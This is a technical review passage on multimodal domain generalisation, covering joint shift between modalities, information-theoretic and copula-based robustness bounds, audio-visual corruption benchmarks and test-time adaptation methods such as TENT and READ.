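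### Joint shift as a problem of its own

Unlike a plain average, a trained model learns its weights and can exploit the dependence between modalities. Suppose two sensors have error variances of 1 and 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The best weights are 1.57 for the more accurate sensor and −0.57 for the other. The negative weight lets the model use the less accurate sensor to estimate the shared error and subtract it. The combined variance is 0.54, about half that of the better sensor alone. If the correlation drops to zero after deployment, the variance of the same combination rises to 3.78, nearly four times that of the better sensor alone, even though each sensor is as accurate as before.

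Neural networks may learn something similar. *MER-DG* (2026) points out that standard training applies the loss only to the fused prediction,

$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(g(\phi_1(x_1),\dots,\phi_k(x_k)),\,y\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the encoder for modality $i$ and $g$ stands for fusion and classification. Nothing in this objective requires any single encoder to be useful. In the paper's experiments, the encoders overfitted to combinations of features peculiar to the training domains and lost features that would have worked elsewhere. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) removed a modality at test time and compared the examples that the model then got wrong with those it got right. The damage to their internal representations already differed at the layers where modalities interact, before the final classifier.

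On this view, benchmarks should test modalities both separately and together. *MultiBench* did so for artificial noise, disturbing each modality independently in some tests and several at once in others. Oh and colleagues argue that scattered reports of failure are not enough without a formal framework that traces the failures to images, text or both. Yang and Ma object that early fusion gives too little weight to the differences between modalities.

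Joint shift also raises a design question that does not arise with a single modality, which is whether to align domains or fuse modalities first. In *MMDG-Bench*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe interacting gaps between modalities and between domains. When the relation between modalities is stable across domains, they recommend making each modality's representation similar across domains before fusing. When that relation varies, they recommend fusing within each domain first, because aligning each modality separately may force together features that do not correspond. Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Domain Generalization via Modality-Domain Joint Adversarial Training*, work at both levels by training the network so that an auxiliary classifier cannot tell the domain from any one modality's representation or from the fused one. *Learning Invariant Modality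 Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) instead divides each modality into a part with a stable relation to the label and a part specific to the environment.

How would one detect a joint effect? Hu and colleagues replace one factor of a representation with its counterpart from another environment and record how much the prediction changes, $\Delta_i$. They then replace two factors from different modalities together, which gives $\Delta_{ij}$, and compute

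$$I_{ij} = \Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j.$$

Suppose swapping either the voice factor or the face factor alone changes a predicted probability by 0.1, and swapping both changes it by 0.5. The interaction is then 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3, which neither single swap would reveal. This tests directly for joint effects, but it measures changes in the output, and a large change can be a correct response to new conditions. It also covers only pairs of factors, so it can miss a three-way relation like the raised eyebrow.

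Some of the evidence for the joint-shift view is weaker than it looks. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) measured how far test examples lie from the training data. On every test set, the distance was greater for image and question together than for either alone. But some measures guarantee a result like this, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never smaller between two joint distributions than between their marginals. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) also found that the joint score followed the question score more closely than the image score, so much of the "joint" shift may be a shift in the questions.

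### The coverage of the training data

The coverage view starts from the fact that a condition well represented in training is no longer a shift. Varied data can also remove a misleading cue without any special method. In the voice-and-face example, faces match the mood 90 per cent of the time in training. Adding an equally large group in which they match 10 per cent of the time brings the pooled figure to 50 per cent. The face then carries no information about mood, so relying on it does not reduce the training loss that ERM minimises. The developer does not need to know in advance which cue is misleading, but the new group has to differ in how often faces match the mood. If they matched 90 per cent of the time there too, the shortcut would remain.

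Doubts about special methods go back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a test suite for image models. The paper compared ERM with eight domain-generalisation algorithms on seven datasets, holding out one domain at a time for testing. All the algorithms used the same network architectures, data augmentation and search budget for settings, and the study trained 45,900 networks. When the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ERM's accuracy averaged 67.0 per cent and the others' between 65.5 and 67.2. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the study's three methods for choosing settings.

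Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM also outperformed earlier published results on four standard datasets. They suspected that the reasons were a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. Augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and recolours the training images, is an easy way to increase coverage. They also questioned the usual tests, because anyone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few.

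Still, DomainBed held the training data fixed when comparing methods, so it is better evidence that the choice of method mattered little than that data matters more. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) explained ERM's strength differently. They proved a bound on error in unseen domains that depends on the model's complexity, and argued that domain-generalisation methods succeed or fail mostly by how they trade complexity against fit to the training data. On this account, a developer should use ERM with well-chosen regularisation to limit complexity.

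Colored MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, does not fit the pattern. The colour of its handwritten digits predicts the label in some domains and predicts the opposite in another. Although each example is a single image, shape and colour play the same roles as voice and face. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed settings to be chosen with test-domain data, ERM scored 58.5 per cent and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every domain, scored 70.2. No developer could use this oracle comparison in practice. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported 59.9 per cent on the reversed domain with a new method, against 21.1 for ERM and no more than 27.6 for thirteen other algorithms. The largest gains from special methods thus appeared where a relation changed, as the joint-shift view would predict.

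Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to multimodal models in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. They advise practitioners to prioritize the diversity of training domains over the choice of algorithm, because in their benchmark adding a domain helped ERM more than switching to any specialized method.

### Where the views part

Whether joint shift needs its own theory depends on whether it does more damage than the separate shifts added together. If blurred video lowers a model's accuracy by 8 points and noisy sound lowers it by 3, both together might lower it by 11 points or 20. Oh and colleagues first hypothesized that the total loss splits into an image part and a text part. If so, testing one modality at a time would be nearly enough. A theorem with a separate term for dependence would not settle the question, because an upper bound can contain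 a term that is negligible in practice. The survey *Advances in Multimodal Adaptation and Generalization* (2025) still listed theory and better benchmarks among what the field needed.

The redundancy view assumes that modalities can still compensate for each other after the shift, but their errors may then be more correlated than in training. The model must also rely less on a sensor that has become unreliable, without labels to identify it. The right baseline is the best single-modality model on the same shifted data, because a multimodal model that beats the average single-modality model may still do worse than the best one.

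Researchers disagree about whether specialized methods beat a well-tuned ERM model when developers have no data from the target domain. Colored MNIST suggests that the answer could depend on the kind of shift. If so, an average over many datasets would hide the difference.

Broader data might make such methods unnecessary, but the number of combinations of conditions grows quickly with the number of modalities, and no dataset covers them all. The coverage view therefore depends on models that can generalize from some combinations to the rest. Adding a domain usually adds examples too, so a clean test of the domain's effect would hold the number of examples fixed. The source of CLIP's robustness is also disputed. The UCLA group credits its captions and training loss, whereas Fang and colleagues argued in 2022 that diverse training images explain nearly all of it.

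It is also unclear how far these findings apply to patients and robots. Dong's group studied four kinds of shift: between kitchens; between humans, animals and cartoons; between motor speeds; and between languages. A cartoon runner is still running, but the meaning of a heart rate depends on the patient's age, and the meaning of a force reading depends on the robot arm. When the meaning of a measurement changes in this way, a second sensor may not help, and a method that looks for stable relations may find few. Data from the new patients or robot would help, but children's medical records and hours of robot operation are much harder to collect than captioned photographs.

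## What the theory of joint shift proves

Nobody can collect data for every combination of conditions, so a guarantee that also covered untested combinations would be useful. Two attempts at one were published in 2025. Oh and colleagues bound how much worse a model that answers questions about images can get when its inputs change. Yang and Ma bound the average loss of a predictor that combines several modalities.

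### Effective mutual information

Oh and colleagues studied LLaVA, a family of open models that take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training data and $Q$ that of the test data. Each example has an image $v$, a question $t$ and a reference answer $y$, and $x=(v,t)$ is the whole input. The group measures shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

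$$D(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

which is zero for equal distributions and never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Logarithms in this section are natural, so information comes in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. In a visual shift, the divergence is large for images and close to zero for questions. In a text shift it is the other way round, and in the group's joint shift both change.

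In a pilot study, the group started from 90 questions about everyday photographs, similar to the training data. They replaced the images with more unusual ones, translated the questions into other languages, or did both. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4 had also written, and a model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won. Win rates fell as the images or the questions moved further from the training data, and they fell most when both did. A larger drop is expected when both change at once, and it does not show that the joint loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

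For the theory, they replaced the win rate with a quantity they could bound. The mutual information between input and answer measures how much an answer reveals about the image and question behind it. It is not comparable across fields, since medical answers, for instance, draw on a narrower range of words than general ones. The group therefore subtracts the mutual information of the reference answers:

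$$\mathrm{EMI} = I(x;\ \text{model's answer}) - I(x;\ \text{reference answer}).$$

Effective mutual information (EMI) is the mutual information between the input and the model's answers, minus that between the input and the reference answers. Suppose the reference answers carry 2.0 nats about the input on general questions and 1.0 on medical ones, while the model's answers carry 1.8 and 0.6. The model's mutual information drops by 1.2 nats, but its EMI drops by 0.2, from −0.2 to −0.4. The theorems define the performance gap as this drop in EMI, which is EMI on $P$ minus EMI on $Q$.

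The group also proves that EMI is close to a standard preference score if the model is nearly perfect. The two can differ by up to $\delta + 4.4\,\delta^{1/8}$, where $\delta$ is the average divergence of the model's answers from the correct distribution. Because of the eighth root, even $\delta = 0.01$ allows a difference of 2.5 nats. The measured link is more convincing. Across the four models, EMI's rank correlation with win rate was 0.65 to 0.79 on artificial shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 on natural ones.

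### The simple bound and the general bound

The simple bound assumes that three things stay fixed: which images go with a given question, which questions go with a given image, and which answers are right for a given pair. Then

$$\text{gap} \le \hat H\left(\sqrt{D_v} + \sqrt{D_t}\right) + 8\,\Delta^{1/4}.$$

Here $D_v$ is the divergence between training and test images, and $D_t$ is the divergence between training and test questions. $\hat H$ is the largest total, for any single input, of the uncertainty of the correct answer and the uncertainty of the model's answer. $\Delta$ measures how far the overall distribution of the model's answers is from that of the reference answers, on training and test data together.

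The general bound drops all three assumptions and adds

$$\hat H\left(\sqrt{D_{t|v}} + \sqrt{D_{v|t}}\right) + 4\,\mathbb{E}\,D_{y|x}^{1/4}.$$

The bracket covers changes in how images and questions go together, and the last term covers changes in which answers are right.

In one example, half the images show a cat and half a dog, and half the questions mention a cat and half a dog. The question always mentions the animal in the picture during training and always mentions the other one during testing. The right answer is the animal in the picture. The model answers correctly when the picture and question agree, and guesses when they don't. Its answers therefore carry one bit of information about the input in training and none in testing, a gap of 0.69 nats. Neither marginal changes, so $D_v = D_t = 0$ and the bound consists only of the bracket, which is 1.63 nats.

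If the model instead named the animal in the question, every test answer would be wrong but the gap would be zero. As with the reversed faces, this is because mutual information does not distinguish a relationship from its reverse. *DOMIC* (2026), which presents a method for detecting changes in dependence, reports the same weakness in simulated data whose correlation flipped from 0.7 to −0.7. Two scores based on mutual information detected a change in every run but never identified when it happened. An ordinary rank correlation identified the time of the change in at least 98 per cent of runs.

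The bracket is also looser than it needs to be. Midway through the proof, Oh and colleagues bound the effect of changed inputs by $\hat H\sqrt{2D_x}$, where $D_x$ is the divergence between the joint distributions of image and question. In the example this is 0.82, half of 1.63. Splitting the divergence into marginal and conditional terms counts the changed relation between images and questions twice, once in each direction. The split may help an engineer find the source of a shift, but a guarantee could use the joint divergence directly.

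An upper bound cannot show that joint shift does more damage than separate shifts. The simple bound also gives no reason to expect this, because it adds the image and question terms with no extra penalty for changing both.

### When the simple bound applies

If every combination of image and question has positive probability, fixing both conditionals also fixes the marginals, as shown above for the voice and the face. In that case, the assumptions of the simple bound rule out any shift.

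The marginals can change only if the data fall into blocks that share no images and no questions. For example, one block might pair street scenes with questions about traffic, and another X-rays with questions about bones. If street scenes make up 80 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the test data, both marginals change while the pairing within each block stays the same. The simple bound then applies, but $D_v$ and $D_t$ are equal (0.051 in this case), because each reflects only the new mix of blocks. A shift in the images alone is impossible under these assumptions, although Oh and colleagues present it as a special case. Blurring the photographs while keeping the questions, for example, changes $P(v \mid t)$, because each question then comes with different images.

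### The number of possible answers

A more basic problem is that both bounds can fail when there are many possible answers. Suppose a model answers every training question correctly. The test set has 10,000 equally common questions, each with a different right answer, and the model gives all of them the same answer. The input completely determines both the right answer and the model's answer, so $\hat H$ is zero. The rule for what counts as right has not changed either. Only $8\Delta^{1/4}$ remains, which cannot exceed 7.3 here, but the actual gap is $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. This contradicts the general bound, and also the simple one if the test set shares no images or questions with the training set.

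The error comes from a lemma in the proof that bounds the difference between the entropies of two distributions by $4D^{1/4}$, which is never more than 3.7. But the entropy of 100 equally likely answers is 4.6 and the entropy of a single certain answer is zero, so the difference can exceed this bound. A correct inequality has to include the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For answers of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, this logarithm is about 921, so a repaired bound would be very loose for free text unless the model's answers had almost the same distribution as the reference answers. The intermediate result $\hat H\sqrt{2D_x}$ does not use the lemma.

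### What the experiments tested

Oh and colleagues tested 61 shifts in their main experiments. Of these, 34 were synthetic and combined blurred or frosted photographs with typing errors or replaced words, at several strengths. The other 27 were natural and combined three groups of unfamiliar images, from easy to hard, with translations into six languages. Testing each shift on two versions of LLaVA, in two sizes each, gave 136 synthetic and 108 natural cases.

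The correlation between the estimated performance gap and the estimated simple bound was 0.746 for synthetic shifts and 0.565 for natural ones, so the bound accounts for about 56 and 32 per cent of the variation in the gap, respectively. For natural shifts, the correlation ranged from 0.273 to 0.659 depending on the methods used to estimate information and divergence.

Doubling or halving the bound would leave these correlations unchanged, so they do not show that the gap stays below it. The cases are also far from independent, because the same models and questions recur throughout. Most importantly for joint shift, the group tested only the simple bound, on data that break its assumptions. The general bound might cover shifts driven by spurious correlations, but they left those to future work. Their results support the simple formula as a rough indicator of the damage from corrupting or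 replacing images and questions, but the group did not test the terms for a changed relation between images and questions.

Later work extended the simple version. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025) derives a related bound for a model's internal representations. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (Li, Lang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to chatbots that play a character. The input consists of three texts: a description of the user, a description of the character, and the dialogue so far. The team tuned eleven language models and tested them under eleven shifts. The original EMI correlated only weakly with scores from language-model judges, but the correlation became strong when the team added generated reasoning about how user, character and dialogue fit together.

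But their bound contains only the three marginal divergences and an output term. As stated, it requires only that the right response to a given input stay the same. The cat-and-dog example contradicts this bound if we replace the picture with a user and the question with a character, and keep the dialogue constant. None of the marginals change, and the model's answers have the right overall distribution in both datasets, so the bound is zero, but the gap is 0.69. Li and colleagues would have to either add a term for the relation between the parts or hold that relation fixed, which would bring back the restrictions of the simple bound.

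### Worst-case loss with a fixed copula

Yang and Ma start from distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training distribution $P$, as ERM does, one chooses a set of distributions around $P$ and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

$$\min_f\ \max_{Q \text{ near } P}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}].$$

The result depends on how distance from the training distribution $P$ is defined. Here it is the chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}_P[(q/p-1)^2]$, which is large when $Q$ makes some examples much more common than they were in training. Each modality $k$ has its own limit $\rho_k$ on how far its marginal can move.

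Yang and Ma use copulas to hold the dependence between modalities fixed. To construct a copula, one replaces every measurement with its percentile, so a recording louder than 90 per cent of the others becomes 0.9. Every modality then has the same flat distribution between 0 and 1, and the joint distribution of the percentiles (the copula) contains only the dependence. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution of numerical variables splits into its marginals and a copula. Yang and Ma assume that the copula is shared and that the rule from input to label stays the same.

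If the joint divergence is at most $\mathcal{B}$, the worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] + \sqrt{\mathcal{B}}\;\mathrm{sd}(\text{loss}).$$

Let $w = q/p$ be the weight that a shift gives to an example. The shift changes the average loss by $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\text{loss} - \text{mean loss})]$, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the standard deviation of $w$ times that of the loss. The worst shift gives each example extra weight in proportion to how far its loss exceeds the mean, and it attains this bound as long as no weight becomes negative. A model whose loss varies across examples is therefore more exposed to shift than one that does equally well on all of them.

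For the radius $\mathcal{B}$, Yang and Ma derive

$$\mathcal{B} = \sum_k \rho_k + 2\sum_{i<j} |\gamma_{ij}|\sqrt{\rho_i \rho_j},$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ measures how strongly the weight changes in two modalities correlate. Take a classifier with a 10 per cent error rate. Its loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9} = 0.3$. Let $\rho = 0.1$ for both of two modalities. With $\gamma = 0$, $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.2 and the added risk is 0.134, for a worst-case error rate of 23.4 per cent. With $\gamma = 1$, $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.4, the added risk is 0.190 and the error rate is 29.0 per cent.

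The formula for $\mathcal{B}$ is only reliable for nearly independent modalities. Its derivation multiplies the density ratios of the separate modalities and leaves out the ratio of copula densities, which generally differs from 1 even when the copula stays fixed. Suppose two Gaussian measurements have a correlation of 0.9, and the mean of one shifts so that its divergence is 0.1, while the other measurement and the copula stay the same. The formula gives $\mathcal{B} = 0.1$, but the true joint divergence is 0.65 because the shift produces combinations of measurements that were very rare in training. With a loss deviation of 0.3, the added risk is up to 0.24, rather than the 0.09 obtained from the formula.

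A simulation in the paper shows the same discrepancy. When the correlation between two Gaussian measurements rose from 0 to 0.6, the average joint divergence rose about fivefold, from 0.875 to 4.499, but the formula would allow a factor of about 1.6. The fivefold figure is unstable because a few extreme trials dominate the averages.

The assumption of a shared copula also excludes dependence shift. If no marginal moves, every $\rho_k$ is zero, so $\mathcal{B}$ is zero and the theory predicts no added risk. Yet in the voice-and-face example, the face reader's error rate rose from 10 to 50 per cent with both marginals unchanged. The worst-case formula covers this increase when given the example's joint divergence of 1.78, since $0.1 + \sqrt{1.78} \times 0.3 = 0.5$, but the theory provides no way to choose a radius that allows for changes in dependence.

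Percentiles are defined for single numbers but not for whole pictures or sentences, so Yang and Ma assume that an encoder reduces each modality to one number. They say this isolates the role of correlation without loss of conceptual generality. But if the number for a face measures how much it smiles, the analysis can't detect a change in how head movements relate to tone of voice. Real encoders output hundreds of numbers per modality, and the relation between two such lists can change in many more ways than a single correlation can describe.

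In a simulation with four modalities, robust training reduced the error from 4.65 to 3.71 when the mean of one modality shifted in the test data and the shift carried over to the others. The gains were much smaller on two tasks with real data, which were assigning HuffPost articles to sections of the site and making predictions about hospital patients from tables, time series, text and images. In both tasks, the test data came from a later period than the training data.

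| Data | Training | Median accuracy | Middle half of results | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | ordinary | 0.580 | 0.567–0.592 | 0.018 |
| News | robust | 0.585 | 0.574–0.595 | 0.016 |
| Hospital | ordinary | 0.603 | 0.590–0.614 | 0.019 |
| Hospital | robust | 0.615 | 0.603–0.627 | 0.017 |

Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the results, and the ranges overlap. With enough runs, these differences in the median could still be real, but they would matter little in practice.

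These comparisons also cannot show that treating modalities separately helps, because the baseline was training without robustness. The modalities enter the training objective only through $\mathcal{B}$, so a robust method that treats all inputs as one block and uses the same radius would minimise the same objective. The paper's formal comparison with merging all features at the start is about computing time, which is lower when several small models replace one large one.

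### Letting the dependence change

An appendix by Yang and Ma comes closer to covering dependence shift. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest form the bound is

$$W(P,Q) \le \Delta_P + \sum_k \rho_k + \Delta_Q,$$

where $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_Q$ measure how far the modalities are from independence in the training and test data. The proof goes from $P$ to an independent version of $P$, from there to an independent version of $Q$, and finally to $Q$. Nothing in this argument requires a shared copula. However, the result is crude: if nothing shifts at all, the bound is $2\Delta_P$ instead of zero.

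Gao and Kleywegt (2017) had already developed a more precise tool in operations research. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Dependence Structure*, they define a set of distributions using two limits. The first, $R_0$, limits the ordinary Wasserstein distance from the training distribution. The second, $r_0$, limits the distance after every value is converted to its percentile in the training data. If the marginals stay fixed, this percentile distance is exactly the distance between the two copulas, so $r_0$ limits how much the dependence may change. The percentile distance also includes part of any movement in the marginals. They convert the search for the worst distribution into a form suited to computation.

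Related work has since appeared in energy and finance. *Embedding Dependencies Between Wind Farms in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2021) criticises earlier copula methods for assuming known marginals, and discusses sets in which both the marginals and the copula are uncertain. *Robust Utility Maximization with Intractable Claims under Distributional Ambiguity* (2025) combines uncertainty about marginals with a worst-case relation between an investment and another source of profit or loss.

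Two papers from 2026 drop or loosen the assumption of a fixed copula. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) studies the worst case over every possible dependence, with the distribution of each loss held fixed. If two detectors each miss 10 per cent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 per cent of the time. Under the worst dependence, they always miss the same pedestrians, so the figure is 10 per cent. A car that brakes when either detector fires could therefore miss up to ten times as many pedestrians as under independence, without any change in either detector's miss rate. If the car needs both detectors to fire, it misses 19 per cent under independence and 20 per cent in the worst case. The harm from a change in dependence therefore depends heavily on the fusion rule.

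The pedestrian calculation requires fixed miss rates, which is a stronger condition than fixed input marginals, as the face reader's errors show. Allowing for any possible dependence may also be too pessimistic. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) instead considers joint distributions within a chosen distance of a reference copula and reference marginals.

Unpaired test data do not determine that distance, so someone still has to choose it. A developer who has voices from one group of new users and faces from another can estimate both marginals but not the dependence between them. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes the same kind of problem for features and labels, where the marginal distributions are known but joint observations are missing, and compares it to estimating a copula.

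No 2026 paper appears to have applied these sets with a separate limit on dependence to multimodal neural networks. The closest general result is a learning bound in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, which includes a measure of concept shift that one can estimate from samples. The bound treats the input as one block, so it allows the relation between modalities to change but does not separate the effect of that change from the effect of new marginals.

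For trained networks, the evidence that dependence matters comes from measurements rather than proofs. *MER-DG* used recordings from several kitchens to compare video and audio encoders trained alone with encoders trained through fusion. For clips of the same action in familiar and new kitchens, fusion training made the representations 14 to 29 per cent less similar, depending on the encoder and the measure. In the paper's example of a relation that breaks, the sound level in a quiet kitchen rises exactly when the knife is visibly moving, but in a noisy kitchen it does not. The lower similarity fits the joint-shift view, but a new kitchen also changes the pictures and the sounds themselves. To isolate the dependence, an experiment would have to change the pairing of sound and picture while keeping both marginals fixed.

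## When one modality makes up for another, and when it cannot

Experiments that corrupt pictures and sounds change the marginals, so they cannot isolate the dependence between modalities. But they can measure whether corrupting two modalities together does as much damage as the sum of corrupting each alone. Early robustness studies, such as the one in which Qiu and colleagues perturbed images and text (released in 2022, published in 2024), left this question largely open. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) lists only one earlier benchmark that corrupted sound and picture at the same time, and it covered only speech recognition.

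### Corrupting picture and sound together

The benchmark of Maharana and colleagues applies matching corruptions to both modalities of a video clip. In "rain", bluish drops cover the frames and a recording of heavy rain covers the sound. "Smoke" combines a grey haze with sirens and alarms, and "Gaussian" adds random noise to both the pixels and the waveform. The benchmark has 15 corruption types at five severities, for a total of 75 conditions. For most types, the signal-to-noise ratio determines how severe the sound corruption is. At the mildest level the original sound has 10,000 times the power of the noise, and at the strongest they have equal power.

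The group corrupted the test portions of four datasets. AudioSet-2C has 16,742 clips in 527 classes, VGGSound-2C has 14,046 clips in 309 classes, and Kinetics-2C has 3,111 clips in 32 classes. EpicKitchens-2C has 205 longer recordings that people made with wearable cameras while cooking. The "2C" stands for two corrupted modalities.

The most detailed results are for CAV-MAE, which encodes the sound and one video frame separately and then processes both in a joint encoder. For this model, the group also measured accuracy with only one modality corrupted. The table gives averages over the 15 corruption types at the highest severity, with losses in percentage points.

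| Test set | Clean accuracy | Loss, video corrupted | Loss, audio corrupted | Sum of the two | Loss, both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound-2C | 65.50% | 9.46 | 15.02 | 24.48 | 29.94 |
| Kinetics-2C | 88.10% | 12.64 | 7.07 | 19.71 | 29.95 |

Let $\Delta_V$, $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_{AV}$ be the losses with corrupted video, corrupted audio and both. The interaction is the part of the joint loss that the single losses do not account for:

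$$I = \Delta_{AV} - \Delta_A - \Delta_V.$$

The interaction has the same form as Hu and colleagues' measure for swapped factors, but uses accuracy in place of the model's output. It is about 5.5 points on VGGSound-2C and about 10.2 on Kinetics-2C. Sampling error is too small to explain either value, since even with 3,111 clips the standard error of a single accuracy figure is below 0.9 points.

The choice of scale could matter more, because losses that add up in percentage points do not add up as proportions. If each corruption removed a fixed proportion of the correct answers, accuracy under both would be 43.2 per cent on VGGSound-2C and 69.4 per cent on Kinetics-2C. If each lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by a fixed amount, accuracy would be 40.6 and 64.0 per cent. The measured accuracies are 35.5 and 58.2 per cent, so joint corruption does extra damage on all three scales, although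 the excess on Kinetics-2C shrinks to about 6 points on the log-odds scale.

### Lost backup or matched corruption

An interaction of this kind can arise without any relation between the corruptions. Suppose a model errs only when both modalities fail, and that they fail independently. On clean data the picture fails with probability $f_V$ and the sound with probability $f_A$, and corruption raises these by $d_V$ and $d_A$. The error rate with both corrupted is $(f_V+d_V)(f_A+d_A)$. Corrupting only the picture costs $d_V f_A$, and corrupting only the sound costs $d_A f_V$. Subtracting these from the joint loss leaves

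$$I = d_V\,d_A.$$

For example, if each modality independently fails 10 per cent of the time when clean and 50 per cent when corrupted, and the model errs only when both fail, corrupting one modality lowers accuracy by 4 points and corrupting both lowers it by 24. The interaction is the 16 points by which the joint loss exceeds the sum of the two single losses. A single corruption does little harm because the clean modality usually still works, and the joint loss is large because neither modality can reliably make up for the other.

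For a model that needs both modalities to succeed, the same algebra gives $I = -d_V d_A$. With the same failure rates, accuracy is 81 per cent on clean data, 45 per cent with one corruption and 25 per cent with both, so the joint loss of 56 points is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, 72 points. The sign of the interaction therefore indicates whether the model can mostly succeed with either modality or mostly needs both. CAV-MAE fits neither case exactly, but its interactions are positive on both datasets, which fits the first case better.

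The other possible cause is the matching of the corruptions, which Maharana and colleagues present as the distinctive feature of their benchmark. Matching could matter if the types that ruin the picture also tend to ruin the sound. In the backup model, the average interaction over all types is

$$\overline{d_V d_A} = \bar d_V\,\bar d_A + \operatorname{cov}(d_V, d_A).$$

The covariance is the amount that the matching adds to the average interaction. Suppose half the types are mild and raise each failure rate by 0.1, and the other half are severe and raise it by 0.5. If mild types are paired with mild and severe with severe, the average interaction is 13 points. If types are paired at random, it is 9 points, so the matching accounts for 4 of the 13 points.

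Separating the two causes would require a control with simultaneous but unrelated corruptions, such as rain on the picture and sirens in the sound. The benchmark has no such control, but testing all 225 pairings of the 15 types, or a random sample of them, would provide one. The covariance can't be calculated from the published single-modality losses either, because they are averages over the 15 types. *Bridging Modalities via Progressive Re-alignment* crosses video and audio corruptions and so includes unrelated pairs, but it uses other corruption types, so its results can't serve as the control.

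The word "correlated" is also easy to misread. Within one condition, every clip has the same type of corruption at the same severity, so the severities of the picture and sound noise cannot vary together from clip to clip. The group also describes separate procedures for generating the two kinds of noise. This is a simultaneous shift, matched from condition to condition, and the results provide little evidence about pure dependence shift. Until someone runs the control, lost backup is the simpler explanation of the interaction, because it requires only that the two modalities share some information.

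Enough of that information survives for people to use. The group showed 30 difficult clips from VGGSound-2C, at the highest severity, to 30 volunteers, who identified about 89 per cent of them. The volunteers chose from 20 labels, not 309, so the figure is not comparable with CAV-MAE's 35.5 per cent, but such a высок score makes it unlikely that the corruption destroyed most of the evidence. CAV-MAE also lost most of its ability to match pictures with sounds, which leaves it little basis for deciding which to rely on. On a sample of AudioSet clips, it ranked the right sound first for 16.63 per cent of clean pictures and 0.97 per cent of corrupted ones.

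### Adapting a model during use

Test-time adaptation tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by updating a trained model on the unlabelled test data. Without labels, the model needs some other objective. TENT, a well-known method from 2021, minimises the entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is low when the model is confident, and accurate predictions tend to be confident. TENT changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The weakness of this objective is that a model can reach zero entropy by predicting the same class with certainty for every clip.

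On VGGSound-2C, TENT lowered CAV-MAE's accuracy from 35.54 to 19.09 per cent, and accuracy under Gaussian noise fell to 1.04 per cent. When Maharana and colleagues ran TENT on one corruption after another without resetting the model, accuracy settled at 0.33 per cent, close to the roughly 0.32 per cent that always predicting the same one of the 309 classes would score. On Kinetics-2C, which has fewer classes and where initial accuracy was higher, TENT made almost no difference as long as the model was reset for each corruption (58.30 per cent against 58.15).

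This failure can also occur when only one modality is corrupted. In an earlier test, reported in *Test-Time Adaptation Against Multi-Modal Reliability Bias*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) corrupted the audio in VGGSound and left the video clean. TENT reduced accuracy from 25.6 to 4.5 per cent. Sound is the more informative modality in that dataset, so corrupting it alone produced enough confident errors to mislead the adaptation.

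Yang's group proposed a different method, READ, which changes how the model combines its modalities. CAV-MAE's joint encoder cuts sound and picture into small pieces and computes attention weights between them,

$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

For each piece, the network computes a query (a row of $Q$) and a key (a row of $K$), both of length $d$. A piece receives more weight when its key matches another's query. A third matrix, $V$, contains the information that these weights combine. READ keeps the separate encoders fixed and updates only the parameters that produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$, so that the fused representation can rely less on the corrupted modality.

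READ also replaces the entropy objective. If $p$ is the probability of the model's top class, the loss for one example is

$$p\,\log\frac{e\gamma}{p},$$

and its slope is $\log(\gamma/p)$. Yang's group sets $\gamma = 1/e \approx 0.37$. At $p=0.8$ the slope is −0.78, so training makes the model more confident. At $p=0.4$ it is only −0.08, and the example has little influence. At $p=0.2$ the slope is 0.61, and training reduces the model's confidence further. A second term keeps the predictions spread over the classes, which counters collapse onto one class.

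READ's choice of which parameters to update and its objective both matter. On Kinetics clips with artificial fog and clean sound, the unadapted model scored 46.7 per cent and READ scored 57.4 per cent. Updating the same attention parameters with TENT's objective gave 22.7 per cent, because the model then learned from its own errors.

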